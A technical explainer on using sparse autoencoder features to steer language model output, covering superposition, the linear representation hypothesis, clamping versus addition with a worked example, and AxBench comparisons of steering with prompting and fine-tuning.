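# Making sparse autoencoder features reliable enough to steer what language models write

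## What sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are, and what reliable control would require

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits a language model's internal activity into many parts, which researchers call features. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a landmark, a bug in a program or a tone of flattery. Researchers first used the method to study what goes on inside language models, but the features can also be used to control what a model writes. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal space, and adding that direction to the model's activity as it writes tends to push the text toward the feature's subject. This is called steering, and any vector added for this purpose is a steering vector. Steering doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights, but it is much less reliable than its best-known examples suggest.

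### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer.

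Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from input to output that each layer reads from and writes to. The residual stream is a natural place to intervene because anything someone adds at a middle layer stays in the total for later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

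An activation reflects only its own token and the text before it. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", the model has the same activation at "bar" because the words that settle its meaning come later. A steering vector likewise affects only what follows it, and people who steer often add it at every token.

### Superposition

In some layers, researchers call the individual numbers in an activation neurons. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it doesn't stand for just one thing. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

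The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained the networks to compress artificial inputs, each made of several features, into fewer dimensions and then recover the originals. With five features and two dimensions, when the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

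Because features overlap, when one is active its neighbours look faintly active too, an effect known as interference. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a simple non-linear step that sets negative values to zero can remove much of the remaining noise. Elhage and colleagues found no superposition without that step. They also warned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Capacity, at least, is not an obstacle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must remain readable by a linear operation.

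Superposition complicates steering because a large push along one direction is also a small push along many others that overlap with it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All talk of directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation extending further along the direction expresses the concept more strongly. The idea owes much to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Adding a fixed male-to-female vector to "king" therefore gives a vector near "queen", which is a simple form of steering. But the pattern was inconsistent even in word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

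Their survey separates a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, because in two language models the days of the week lie on a circle, and in several others the numbers in two-digit sums lie on a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because showing that one concept in one model is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Most work on sparse autoencoders and steering vectors assumes the weak version. The mathematical results that researchers cite to support it cover only a model's last layer, while steering often takes place in the middle layers.

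Much also depends on which feature researchers look for. Lee and colleagues discuss a model trained on the board game Othello. A linear readout of whether a stone was black or white was right 62% to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead used a readout of whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. From the first test alone, they would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

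The hypothesis also combines two claims: that a linear readout can measure a concept, and that adding a vector can change it. One can be true without the other, and steering needs the second. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied vectors built from contrasting examples of 36 behaviours and concluded that they become unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

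### The sparse autoencoder

If each feature has a direction and is rarely active, researchers can look for features without deciding in advance what they are. They search for a large set of directions such that each activation is a weighted sum of just a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and notes that this is an old problem in statistics called sparse dictionary learning.

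A sparse autoencoder does it in two steps. Let x be an activation. The encoder turns it into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The autoencoder learns the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Its simplest form, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Each row of W_dec is one feature's decoder direction. If only features 12 and 907 are active for some token, at 4 and 1.5, the rebuilt activation is four times the direction of feature 12, plus one and a half times the direction of feature 907, plus b_dec. The full set of features is the dictionary, and the difference between the original and rebuilt activations, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

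Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few features, and λ sets the tradeoff between them. A common penalty is the sum of the feature activations, but it also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. Two popular variants change σ. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active features directly.

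This loss doesn't measure what the model writes. It rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations from only a few features at a time, so any usefulness those features have for steering is a by-product. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as a detector and the decoder as the generative part, and they expect the decoder to represent a feature more cleanly. This is why people normally steer with the decoder direction.

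### How features get their labels

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unnamed directions. To name a feature, researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. With millions of features, nobody can do this by hand, so a second language model usually reads the top passages and writes a short description, which is called the feature's label.

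*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to check a label. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activations on text it had not seen. Its predictions were much more accurate for the features. Claude also rated about a thousand activating passages for each of four hand-picked features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the labels very well, but weak ones fitted less well. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist sights. The team found it harder to test whether a feature is active every time its subject comes up.

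All these checks concern the input text. A label written from activating passages describes what turns a feature on, but steering requires knowing what the feature does once it is on. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the subject of the text, while amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary".

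### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic made feature steering widely known in May 2024 with a demonstration on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was then offering to customers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

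One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in many languages and even in pictures, although the dictionary was trained only on text. The team clamped the feature, which means holding its activation at a fixed value whatever the input, at ten times the highest value observed. The model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping other features had similarly clear effects. When the team clamped a "code error" feature high, the model made up an error message for a correct program. Clamping the same feature to a negative value made the model ignore a real bug and predict the output of the corrected program.

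In the same week, Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours, and its *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model behaved. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended paying the toll to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not given the model hidden instructions to play a part or trained it further, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

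The experiments are good evidence that some features influence the output in the way their labels suggest. The team wrote the labels from passages where the features were active, then tested the labels by switching the features on in conversations where they would otherwise have been inactive, and the predicted subject appeared in the output.

They are much weaker evidence of usable control. The surgical change made the model bring up the bridge in reply to most questions, relevant or not. Templeton and colleagues presented individual cases and gave no success rate for the dictionary as a whole. They usually had to push a feature beyond any value it reached on ordinary text to get an interesting effect, and the value needed differed from feature to feature. At around a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as a single token repeated endlessly. Coverage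 was also incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison between features and simpler steering vectors. They built each vector from the one or two examples that had led them to a feature, subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. In two cases out of seven the vector steered about as well as the feature, and in the other five only the feature worked. But they had chosen all seven cases because the feature was already known to work, which favoured features. They left a rigorous comparison to later work and noted that with more examples the simpler vectors might do as well or better. They expected features to be useful mainly because a dictionary, which takes a lot of compute to train but only has to be trained once, supplies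 millions of candidate directions, including some for concepts that nobody would have thought to collect examples of.

### Five conditions for reliable control

Controlled generation means giving a text a chosen property while keeping it fluent and responsive to the request. Each part is easy to achieve alone, since a model can show the property just by repeating a word such as "bridge", and an unsteered model is already fluent. Arad and colleagues therefore define successful steering as a minimal change that adds or removes a concept while preserving the text's quality, and the AxBench benchmark gives separate scores for the concept, fluency and response to the instruction.

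A feature that achieves all this once, on a prompt its discoverers chose, may still be useless as a tool. "Reliable" will mean here that a feature meets five conditions, illustrated with an imaginary feature labelled "sailing":

1. The feature turns up again when someone retrains the dictionary. A second run from a different random starting point also yields a sailing feature, with nearly the same decoder direction.
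2. Its label predicts its effect. Amplifying it produces text about boats and wind, rather than text that would merely make sense after the word "sailing".
3. Its effect changes predictably with strength. Turning it up a little gives a little more sailing, with no sudden leap from no effect to "sail sail sail".
4. The model's other abilities stay intact. With sailing turned up, the model can still split a restaurant bill correctly.
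5. It works across prompts. The same setting brings sailing into a bedtime story and into a speech for a retiring colleague.

Steering vectors from other sources also fall short on several of these points, so the autoencoder is not the only cause of the difficulty. Braun, summarising earlier studies, notes that vectors which work on average often have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on individual inputs. Some behaviours cannot be steered at all, high strengths degrade the text, and a vector may lose its effect when the prompt is reworded. Feature steering can be just as sensitive to wording. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed the "code error" feature on a faulty program, the model continued as if the bug were not there. With one more input marker (">>>") at the end of the prompt, it rewrote the program without the bug.

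The first condition, repeatability, is the least obvious of the five, because a direction that no second training run would find can still steer the model, provided someone keeps the file that contains it. Repeatability protects the work that people do on a feature. Its label, its strength setting and every test of its side effects are specific to one direction. A new version of the model will usually need a new dictionary, and if the sailing feature has no counterpart there, people have to redo all of that work.

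## How a feature is turned into an intervention

Once someone has chosen a feature, steering with it takes a few lines of code that interrupt the model partway through its computation. Researchers write those lines differently, so two people who report steering with the same feature may have done different things to the model. In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model processes the text so far, up to a chosen layer.
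2. The code reads the activation x at that layer.
3. The code replaces x with an edited activation x′.
4. The remaining layers continue from x′ as usual.
5. The code repeats the edit for each new token.

Information in a transformer only moves upward through the layers, so an edit at layer 20 can affect layer 20 and below at later tokens only through the words the model writes. The next activation the code reads reflects the steered text but not the earlier edits themselves, so the edits don't accumulate from token to token.

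### Adding, clamping and removing

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the steering vector:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is the feature's decoder direction and α is the strength. The method adds the same vector, αd, at every token and doesn't need the encoder. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) steers this way with both features and vectors from other sources, which makes the two easy to compare.

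Clamping fixes the level the feature ends up at, rather than the size of the push. Jørgensen and Hansen write out the version that Templeton and colleagues introduced. The code runs x through the autoencoder, which gives the feature activations z and the rebuilt activation x̂(z), and stores the error, e = x − x̂(z). It then sets the chosen feature's entry, z_f, to α and leaves the other entries alone, which gives an edited list z′. Finally it decodes that list and puts the error back:

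x′ = x̂(z′) + e

Removing a feature means clamping it to zero. A negative α goes further and pushes the activation in the opposite direction. For the "code error" feature, Templeton's team used minus five times its maximum activation.

### Clamping is addition with a varying coefficient

The decoder's output is a weighted sum of directions plus a fixed offset. Changing one weight from z_f to α therefore changes the output by (α − z_f) times that feature's direction, d_f:

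x̂(z′) = x̂(z) + (α − z_f)d_f

Adding e, which is x − x̂(z), cancels the reconstruction and leaves

x′ = x + (α − z_f)d_f

So clamping is addition with a coefficient that depends on the input. Where the feature is inactive, z_f is zero and the two edits are identical. Where the feature is already active, clamping adds less, and if z_f is above α, clamping lowers it. Since a feature is inactive on most tokens, the edits usually start out the same. They diverge as steering changes the text, because text full of boats activates a sailing feature on its own. Addition then adds α on top of that activation, while clamping still brings the total to α.

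The cancellation also keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction errors out of the model. The edit uses only the number z_f and the direction d_f from the autoencoder, however badly it reconstructs x.

That protection disappears if the code doesn't add the error back:

x′ = x − e + (α − z_f)d_f

The formula in Arad and colleagues has no error term. It raises the feature's activation by s·a_max, where s is a chosen factor and a_max an activation measured on the prompt, and passes the decoder's output straight to the next layer. This works out as

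x′ = x − e + s·a_max·d_f

Without the error, the model would continue from the rebuilt activation instead of the original, even with s at zero. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the error could account for up to 35% of the variance, and it probably includes some information that the model uses, such as its knowledge of the London boroughs missing from the dictionary. Dropping the error leaves an activation made entirely of dictionary features, which may suit someone studying the dictionary but has no obvious benefit for steering.

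### A worked example

Take a model whose activations have three numbers, and a dictionary of four features with no decoder offset. Their decoder directions all have length 1:

- travel: (1, 0, 0)
- cooking: (0, 1, 0)
- sailing: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- law: (0.8, −0.6, 0)

None of these directions reaches the third number, so whatever the model stores there ends up in the reconstruction error.

At token A, the activation is (5, 4, 2). The encoder gives travel an activation of 2, sailing 5 and the other features 0. The decoder rebuilds 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5, 4, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 2). At token B, the activation is (2, 0, 2). Only travel is active, again at 2, and the error is the same.

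If we steer towards sailing with α = 10, addition contributes 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6, 8, 0) at both tokens. Clamping contributes the same at B, but only 5 units, or (3, 4, 0), at A, because sailing is already at 5 there.

| Edit | Token A, from (5, 4, 2) | Token B, from (2, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 units of sailing | (11, 12, 2) | (8, 8, 2) |
| Clamp sailing to 10, error added back | (8, 8, 2) | (8, 8, 2) |
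| Clamp sailing to 10, error dropped | (8, 8, 0) | (8, 8, 0) |
| Remove sailing, error added back | (2, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 2) |

The tokens differed only in how strongly the sailing feature was active, so clamping the feature makes them identical, while adding the same amount to each preserves the difference. Dropping the reconstruction error also erases the third number, even though the intervention was meant to change only the sailing feature. If that number tracked whether the user had written in French, the model might answer in the wrong language, and researchers would wrongly attribute the mistake to the sailing feature.

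### Addition and clamping compared on a benchmark

Wu and colleagues tested both edits on 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Google's open models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. On an overall scale from 0 to 2, addition averaged 0.165 and clamping 0.088. A variant of clamping that raises a feature to the target but never lowers it scored 0.090.

So wide a gap is puzzling, because the two edits should be mathematically identical wherever the feature is inactive. One possible cause is that the clamping formula printed by Wu and colleagues takes z_f straight from the encoder's matrix multiplication, without the offset or the threshold that sets most entries to zero. If their code did the same, z_f would seldom be exactly zero, and clamping would add a stray amount at nearly every token, even with a low target. That would fit their remark that small clamping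 strengths oddly affected the model much as large ones did. But the formula may only be shorthand. The gap also nearly disappeared at layer 31 of the larger model, where addition scored 0.140 and clamping 0.120. On this evidence addition is the safer default, though the result is only weak evidence against clamping itself.

### Decoder or encoder direction

Steering normally uses a feature's decoder direction, even though the encoder direction is the one that detects the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen justify this with a point that Haufe and colleagues made about brain imaging in 2014. A detector's weights reflect both the signal it detects and whatever it has to ignore or cancel to detect that signal.

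The toy dictionary shows why. Sailing raises both the first and the second number, but travel also raises the first. An encoder can separate them by ignoring the first number and computing sailing as 1.25 times the second, which gives the correct 5 at token A and 0 at token B. Its direction is (0, 1.25, 0). Steering along that direction by adding (0, 8, 0) is the same as adding ten units of sailing and subtracting six units of travel, so the edit would promote sailing but also suppress travel. Steering along the decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), would add only sailing.

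### Which layer

A dictionary is trained on one layer's activations, so choosing a dictionary usually means choosing the layer too. Templeton and colleagues gave three reasons for using the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. It has fewer numbers per token than the hidden part of a layer, so training takes less compute. It sums the outputs of earlier layers, so it may capture features that several layers build jointly. They also expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features. They acknowledged that the dictionary would still miss features partly built in later layers.

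Evidence from Arad and colleagues favours later layers. They sampled 100 features from every layer of the two Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, features mostly matched the words that activated them, but amplifying them barely promoted the words their directions pointed to. In the last third this was reversed, and features in the layers between scored low on both counts. The test covers only the next token, so a middle-layer feature that gradually turned a story towards the sea could fail it.

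Tests on longer text don't clearly show which layer is best. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, Wu's team got better results from features at layer 20 than at layer 31 (0.191 against 0.140). When Arad's team repeated the test with no special selection of features, layer 31 scored higher than layer 20 (0.387 against 0.293). A strength or success rate found at one layer may not hold at another.

### Which tokens

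The code can edit every token, including the prompt, or only those the model generates. Jørgensen and Hansen edit all of them, including the invisible marker at the start of the sequence. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) edits only generated tokens.

Editing activations on the prompt tokens affects the reply from its first word, but it also changes the model's representation of the request. If the feature is about sailing, a model asked to split a restaurant bill may process the request as partly about sailing. Editing only the generated tokens leaves the upper layers' representation of the request unchanged, which should help the model stick to the task. Jedryszek and Crook tried both on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and chose to edit only generated tokens. They selected this setting in combination with sampling and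 strength settings, and don't report its separate effect.

The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation at the last prompt token. If the code doesn't steer that token, the first word is unsteered too, and an opening such as "Sure" or "No" can affect the rest of the reply.

### Units of strength

A steering strength of 10 has to be given in some unit. Raw units are the simplest, but the effect of a given strength then depends on how large the model's activations are and on the length of the decoder direction. Doubling a direction's length and halving the feature's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but the same α now adds a vector twice as long. Many dictionaries avoid this by fixing every direction at length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each feature's activation by the length of its direction. They also rescaled Sonnet's activations so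 that the average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, which makes a typical entry about 1 in size.

Even when their directions have equal length, one feature's activation may peak at 8 on ordinary text and another's at 80. Many researchers therefore express steering strength as a multiple of the feature's largest observed activation. Templeton's team clamped a feature for functions that add numbers to five times its maximum, and Sonnet then gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The maximum depends on which texts have been searched, though this may matter little in practice. Wu's team normally took maxima from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. Recomputing them on the team's own data lowered the average score only from 0.165 to 0.152.

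Other units of strength are based on typical rather than extreme activity. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) clamps a group of hazard-related features to one or two times their average activation on true-positive cases. Arad and colleagues use the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt, so the same factor steers more strongly after some prompts than others. Jedryszek and Crook compared a fixed strength with one scaled to the size of the residual stream. Scaling gave the best average rating from the language model judging the outputs, but the fixed strength often produced a clear change in more outputs.

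| Work | Edit | Unit of strength | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Clamping, error added back | Feature's largest observed activation | −5, 3, 5 and 10 times, among others |
| Wu and colleagues | Addition | Feature's largest activation on Neuronpedia | 14 multiples |
| Arad and colleagues | Addition, error dropped in the formula | Strongest feature's activation on the prompt | 0.2 to 20 times; up to 100 on AxBench |
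| Jørgensen and Hansen | Clamping, error added back | Raw activation | 100 to 575, chosen for each feature |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Addition, direction of length 1 | Raw | 5 |
| *Interpretability without actionability* | Clamping several features | Mean activation on true-positive cases | 1 and 2 times |

The numbers in the last column are not comparable. A raw strength of 5 in Pythia-70M may be a stronger intervention than a raw strength of 100 in Gemma-2-9B. How the output changes as strength increases is a separate problem.

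### What to record

To repeat an intervention, someone else needs:

- the exact model, and the model whose activations the dictionary learned from (for Gemma-2-2B, Wu's team steered the instruction-tuned version with dictionaries trained on the base model);
- the dictionary file and the feature's number in it;
- the layer, and whether the count starts at zero;
- the edit as a formula, including what happens to the error and whether z_f is measured before or after the threshold;
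- the length of the direction and any rescaling of the activations;
- the strength, its unit and the source of any maximum or average;
- which tokens the code edits, including the opening marker and the last prompt token;
- the prompts, the length of the output and the sampling settings.

Jedryszek and Crook describe much of their intervention in a few lines. They steer at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, only on generated tokens, using directions of length 1 and a fixed strength of 5. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7 and sample from the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability.

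Gaps in such a record make results hard to interpret. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test at layer 31, their unselected features scored nearly three times as high as Wu's. They suggest the cause was either a different sample of instructions, which Wu's team had not released, or instability in the language model that graded the outputs. They also used a different grader, and the two teams' printed formulas treat the reconstruction error differently and measure steering strength in different units. Any of these differences could have changed the score, and we can't tell from the published figures which ones did.

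## How steering is scored and how it compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers have to decide what counts as good steering before they choose a feature, because different measures favour different features. Suppose a dictionary has three features related to sailing. The first is active on nearly every text about boats but hardly changes what the model writes. The second makes the model repeat "sail". The third brings a harbour into a story but is often inactive when boats come up. The first would score best on a test of detection and the second on a count of sailing words, while most readers would prefer the third. Researchers who choose a measure after reading the steered text can nearly always find one that favours the feature they like.

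Early work on steering often had no fixed measure. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* criticized the field for relying mainly on subjective demonstrations. It recommended testing in contexts close to the intended use, considering the probabilities the model assigns, making scores comparable across behaviours, and including baselines.

### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts. They ran it at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each of the four settings, they drew 500 concepts from the feature labels on Neuronpedia, most of which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini had written. Every concept comes with a feature that supposedly represents it. One example of a concept is "References to rental services and associated equipment". The team stopped at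 9 billion parameters because the labels for Google's dictionaries on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma were not public.

A feature from an existing dictionary needs no further training, but most of the other methods need examples. The team generated 144 examples for each concept, for less than a cent. Half were answers in which GPT-4o-mini followed an instruction while working in the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the model to be steered. For the prompting baseline, a language model turned the concept's label into an instruction to bring in the concept even where it seemed out of place, and the code put this instruction before the user's request.

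The test used 10 everyday requests per concept. The model wrote up to 128 tokens for each request at each of 14 strengths, from 0.2 to 5 times the maximum activation. Five requests were used to pick the best strength for that concept, and the other five gave the final score. Without this split, a method could score well just because one of its 14 strengths produced a few lucky responses.

### Three scores and their harmonic mean

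GPT-4o-mini separately rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for fluency and for how closely it related to the request (the instruction score).

The team had tried asking the judge for one overall rating, but it usually didn't lower the rating for a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They needed the fluency score because, without it, a model can score well by writing sentence fragments that mention both the concept and the request.

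The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Scores of (2, 1, 1) give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while (2, 2, 0) gives 0, although both have an ordinary average of 1.33. The harmonic mean suits steering because a response that fails completely on one score is usually worthless, however well it does on the others.

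In one of the team's samples, the request is to explain natural selection and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model's answer compared evolution to a sculptor at work and scored 1 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. The answer from the model steered with a feature described natural selection as "a resounding success" and praised the attendees' enthusiasm. It scored 1, 1 and 2, or 1.2 overall.

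The overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Every nonzero score is at least 1, so a method that averages 0.165 must have scored zero on at least 83% of its responses.

The instruction score is lenient because the judge is instructed to consider only whether the response is on topic and to ignore how informative it is. A response that split a restaurant bill wrongly could still get a 2. AxBench therefore mainly tests whether a feature's label predicts its effect across several different requests while the text remains readable. It doesn't test whether a retrained dictionary would contain the feature again, and it would miss most damage to the model's other abilities.

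### The results

Wu and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text. AUROC is the chance that a text containing the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it changes | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations at four layers, through small trained edits | not tested | 0.741 |
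| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small added weight matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with one trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Activations, with one averaged vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | Activations, with a decoder direction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | Activations, with a decoder direction | 0.917 | 0.157 |
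| Linear probe | Activations, with a trained detector's weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The figures are averages over the four settings, except that full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts per setting on the smaller model. Prompting gained most from the larger model. At layer 20, its score rose from 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B, while the score for features rose only from 0.151 to 0.191. Difference-in-means, the supervised vector that needs the least compute, had a 59% win rate against the labelled feature, with ties counted as half a win.

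Wu's team introduced ReFT-r1 along with the benchmark. It is a single vector trained both to detect a concept and to produce it. The reading for how strongly the concept is present is the dot product of the vector with an activation, with negative values set to zero. During training, the code averages the highest readings in a text, multiplies the vector by that average and adds the result to every activation. Training adjusts the vector to make the model more likely to write the example responses that contain the concept, and a penalty pushes the lower readings towards zero. After training, people steer by adding the vector to activations, as they would with a feature.

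Wu's team suggested that learning detection and steering together might be the main reason for ReFT-r1's success, since a vector trained only to make the example responses more likely averaged just 0.026. Later results from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, cast doubt on this. They trained a similar vector without the detection step, and it scored 0.504 and 0.633 at layer 20 of the two models, almost the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509 and 0.630. The original vector may have failed more because of how it was tuned. Wu's team chose the training settings for every method that could detect concepts by how well it detected them, but chose the settings for the fine-tuning methods by how well they steered. This may have lowered the scores of some trained vectors, but it can't explain the low scores of SAE features, which had no training settings to choose.

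### Better detection did not improve steering

The two rows for SAE features differ in how the team chose the feature. In the first, they used the feature labeled with the concept. In the second, they searched the dictionary for the feature whose activation best separated training examples with the concept from those without it. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

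The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors, which is an even clearer example of the same split between detection and steering. This fits the earlier point that a detector's weights make a poor steering direction.

Someone choosing a feature for steering has to consider what the model writes, not just how well the feature recognises a concept.

### Poor labels

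Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores for features partly reflect weak labels. Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. A wrong label lowers a feature's score far more than a prompt's. If the feature labelled "rental services" actually pushes text towards cars, steering with it fails, but prompting the model to write about rental services still usually works.

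Jørgensen and Hansen tried better labels by matching features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches and steered Gemma-2-9B with them. On several forums the features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. As a check, they tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as low as before. Arad and colleagues filtered features by their effect on the output, which raised the average score on the same model to 0.508.

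Prompting still beat feature steering in Jørgensen and Hansen's test, partly because the simpler labels improved prompting too. Feature steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and relevance, which better labels can't fix. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that their test was fairer to features because they chose a strength for each one, whereas AxBench used a single strength for all. But Wu and colleagues say they also chose a strength for each concept. A more important difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag without a well-matched feature, while AxBench needed a feature for each of its 500 concepts. A user who wants text about rental services also needs a feature for that topic and can't switch to another topic that has a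 better match.

### The advantage of prompts

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions and nobody trains them to respond well to added vectors. The objection is good if the aim is to measure how well a dictionary captures what a model represents. It matters much less to someone choosing a tool, because the model they want to control has usually been trained to follow instructions too. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting's lead is important for most practical uses.

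Prompt quality affects the scores, so comparing steering with a hastily written prompt would make steering look better than it should. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that a language model wrote for each concept with one fixed sentence that had a slot for the concept. On Gemma-2-2B, the tailored prompts raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the relevance score by 0.11. The fixed sentence raised the concept score by 0.77 and lowered the relevance score by 0.30.

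### Errors by the judge

Language models make mistakes as judges. Jørgensen and Hansen found several responses that clearly showed the intended concept but got a concept score of 0. With a "training" feature turned up, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. With a "cavalry" feature, it changed a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. With a "spain" feature, it wrote a code comment in Spanish. In another test, an "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney in which he grew up among finches and sparrows, and this also scored 0.

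These mistakes don't always change the overall score. The hypertrophy house also scored 0 for fluency, and the Spanish comment scored 0 for the instruction, so both would still have scored 0 overall. With correct concept scores, the horse and the Disney biography would have scored at least 1 overall.

The scores printed for one sample response in Wu and colleagues appear to be wrong. Asked about natural selection, a strongly steered model wrote only about picnics, laughter and companionship. The printed scores are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, roughly the reverse of what the text deserves. The previous sample has the same scores, so this may be a copying error.

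Both attempts to compare the judge with people were small. According to Yang and colleagues, five people each rated 30 steered responses for AxBench. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the human raters and 0.57 among the humans, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a trial with Danish undergraduates, who gave somewhat higher marks than GPT-4o-mini on some scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but they warn that the sample was small.

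Random errors of this kind largely cancel out in AxBench's averages, which cover 2,500 test responses per method in most settings, so they can't explain why prompting scored five times as high as features. But the score for a single feature is based on only five responses, so one or two wrong zeros can make a usable feature look useless.

### Trained methods catch up with prompting

Since 2025, some trained steering methods have matched or passed prompting on AxBench's score. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a second network that reads a description of a concept and produces a steering vector for it. After training on about 16,000 of AxBench's concepts, the network performed about as well as prompting, even on concepts it had not seen. It has the highest average on Wu and colleagues' public leaderboard, 0.917 against 0.894 for prompting, but its average covers only two of the four settings,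 and prompting averages 0.903 in those two.

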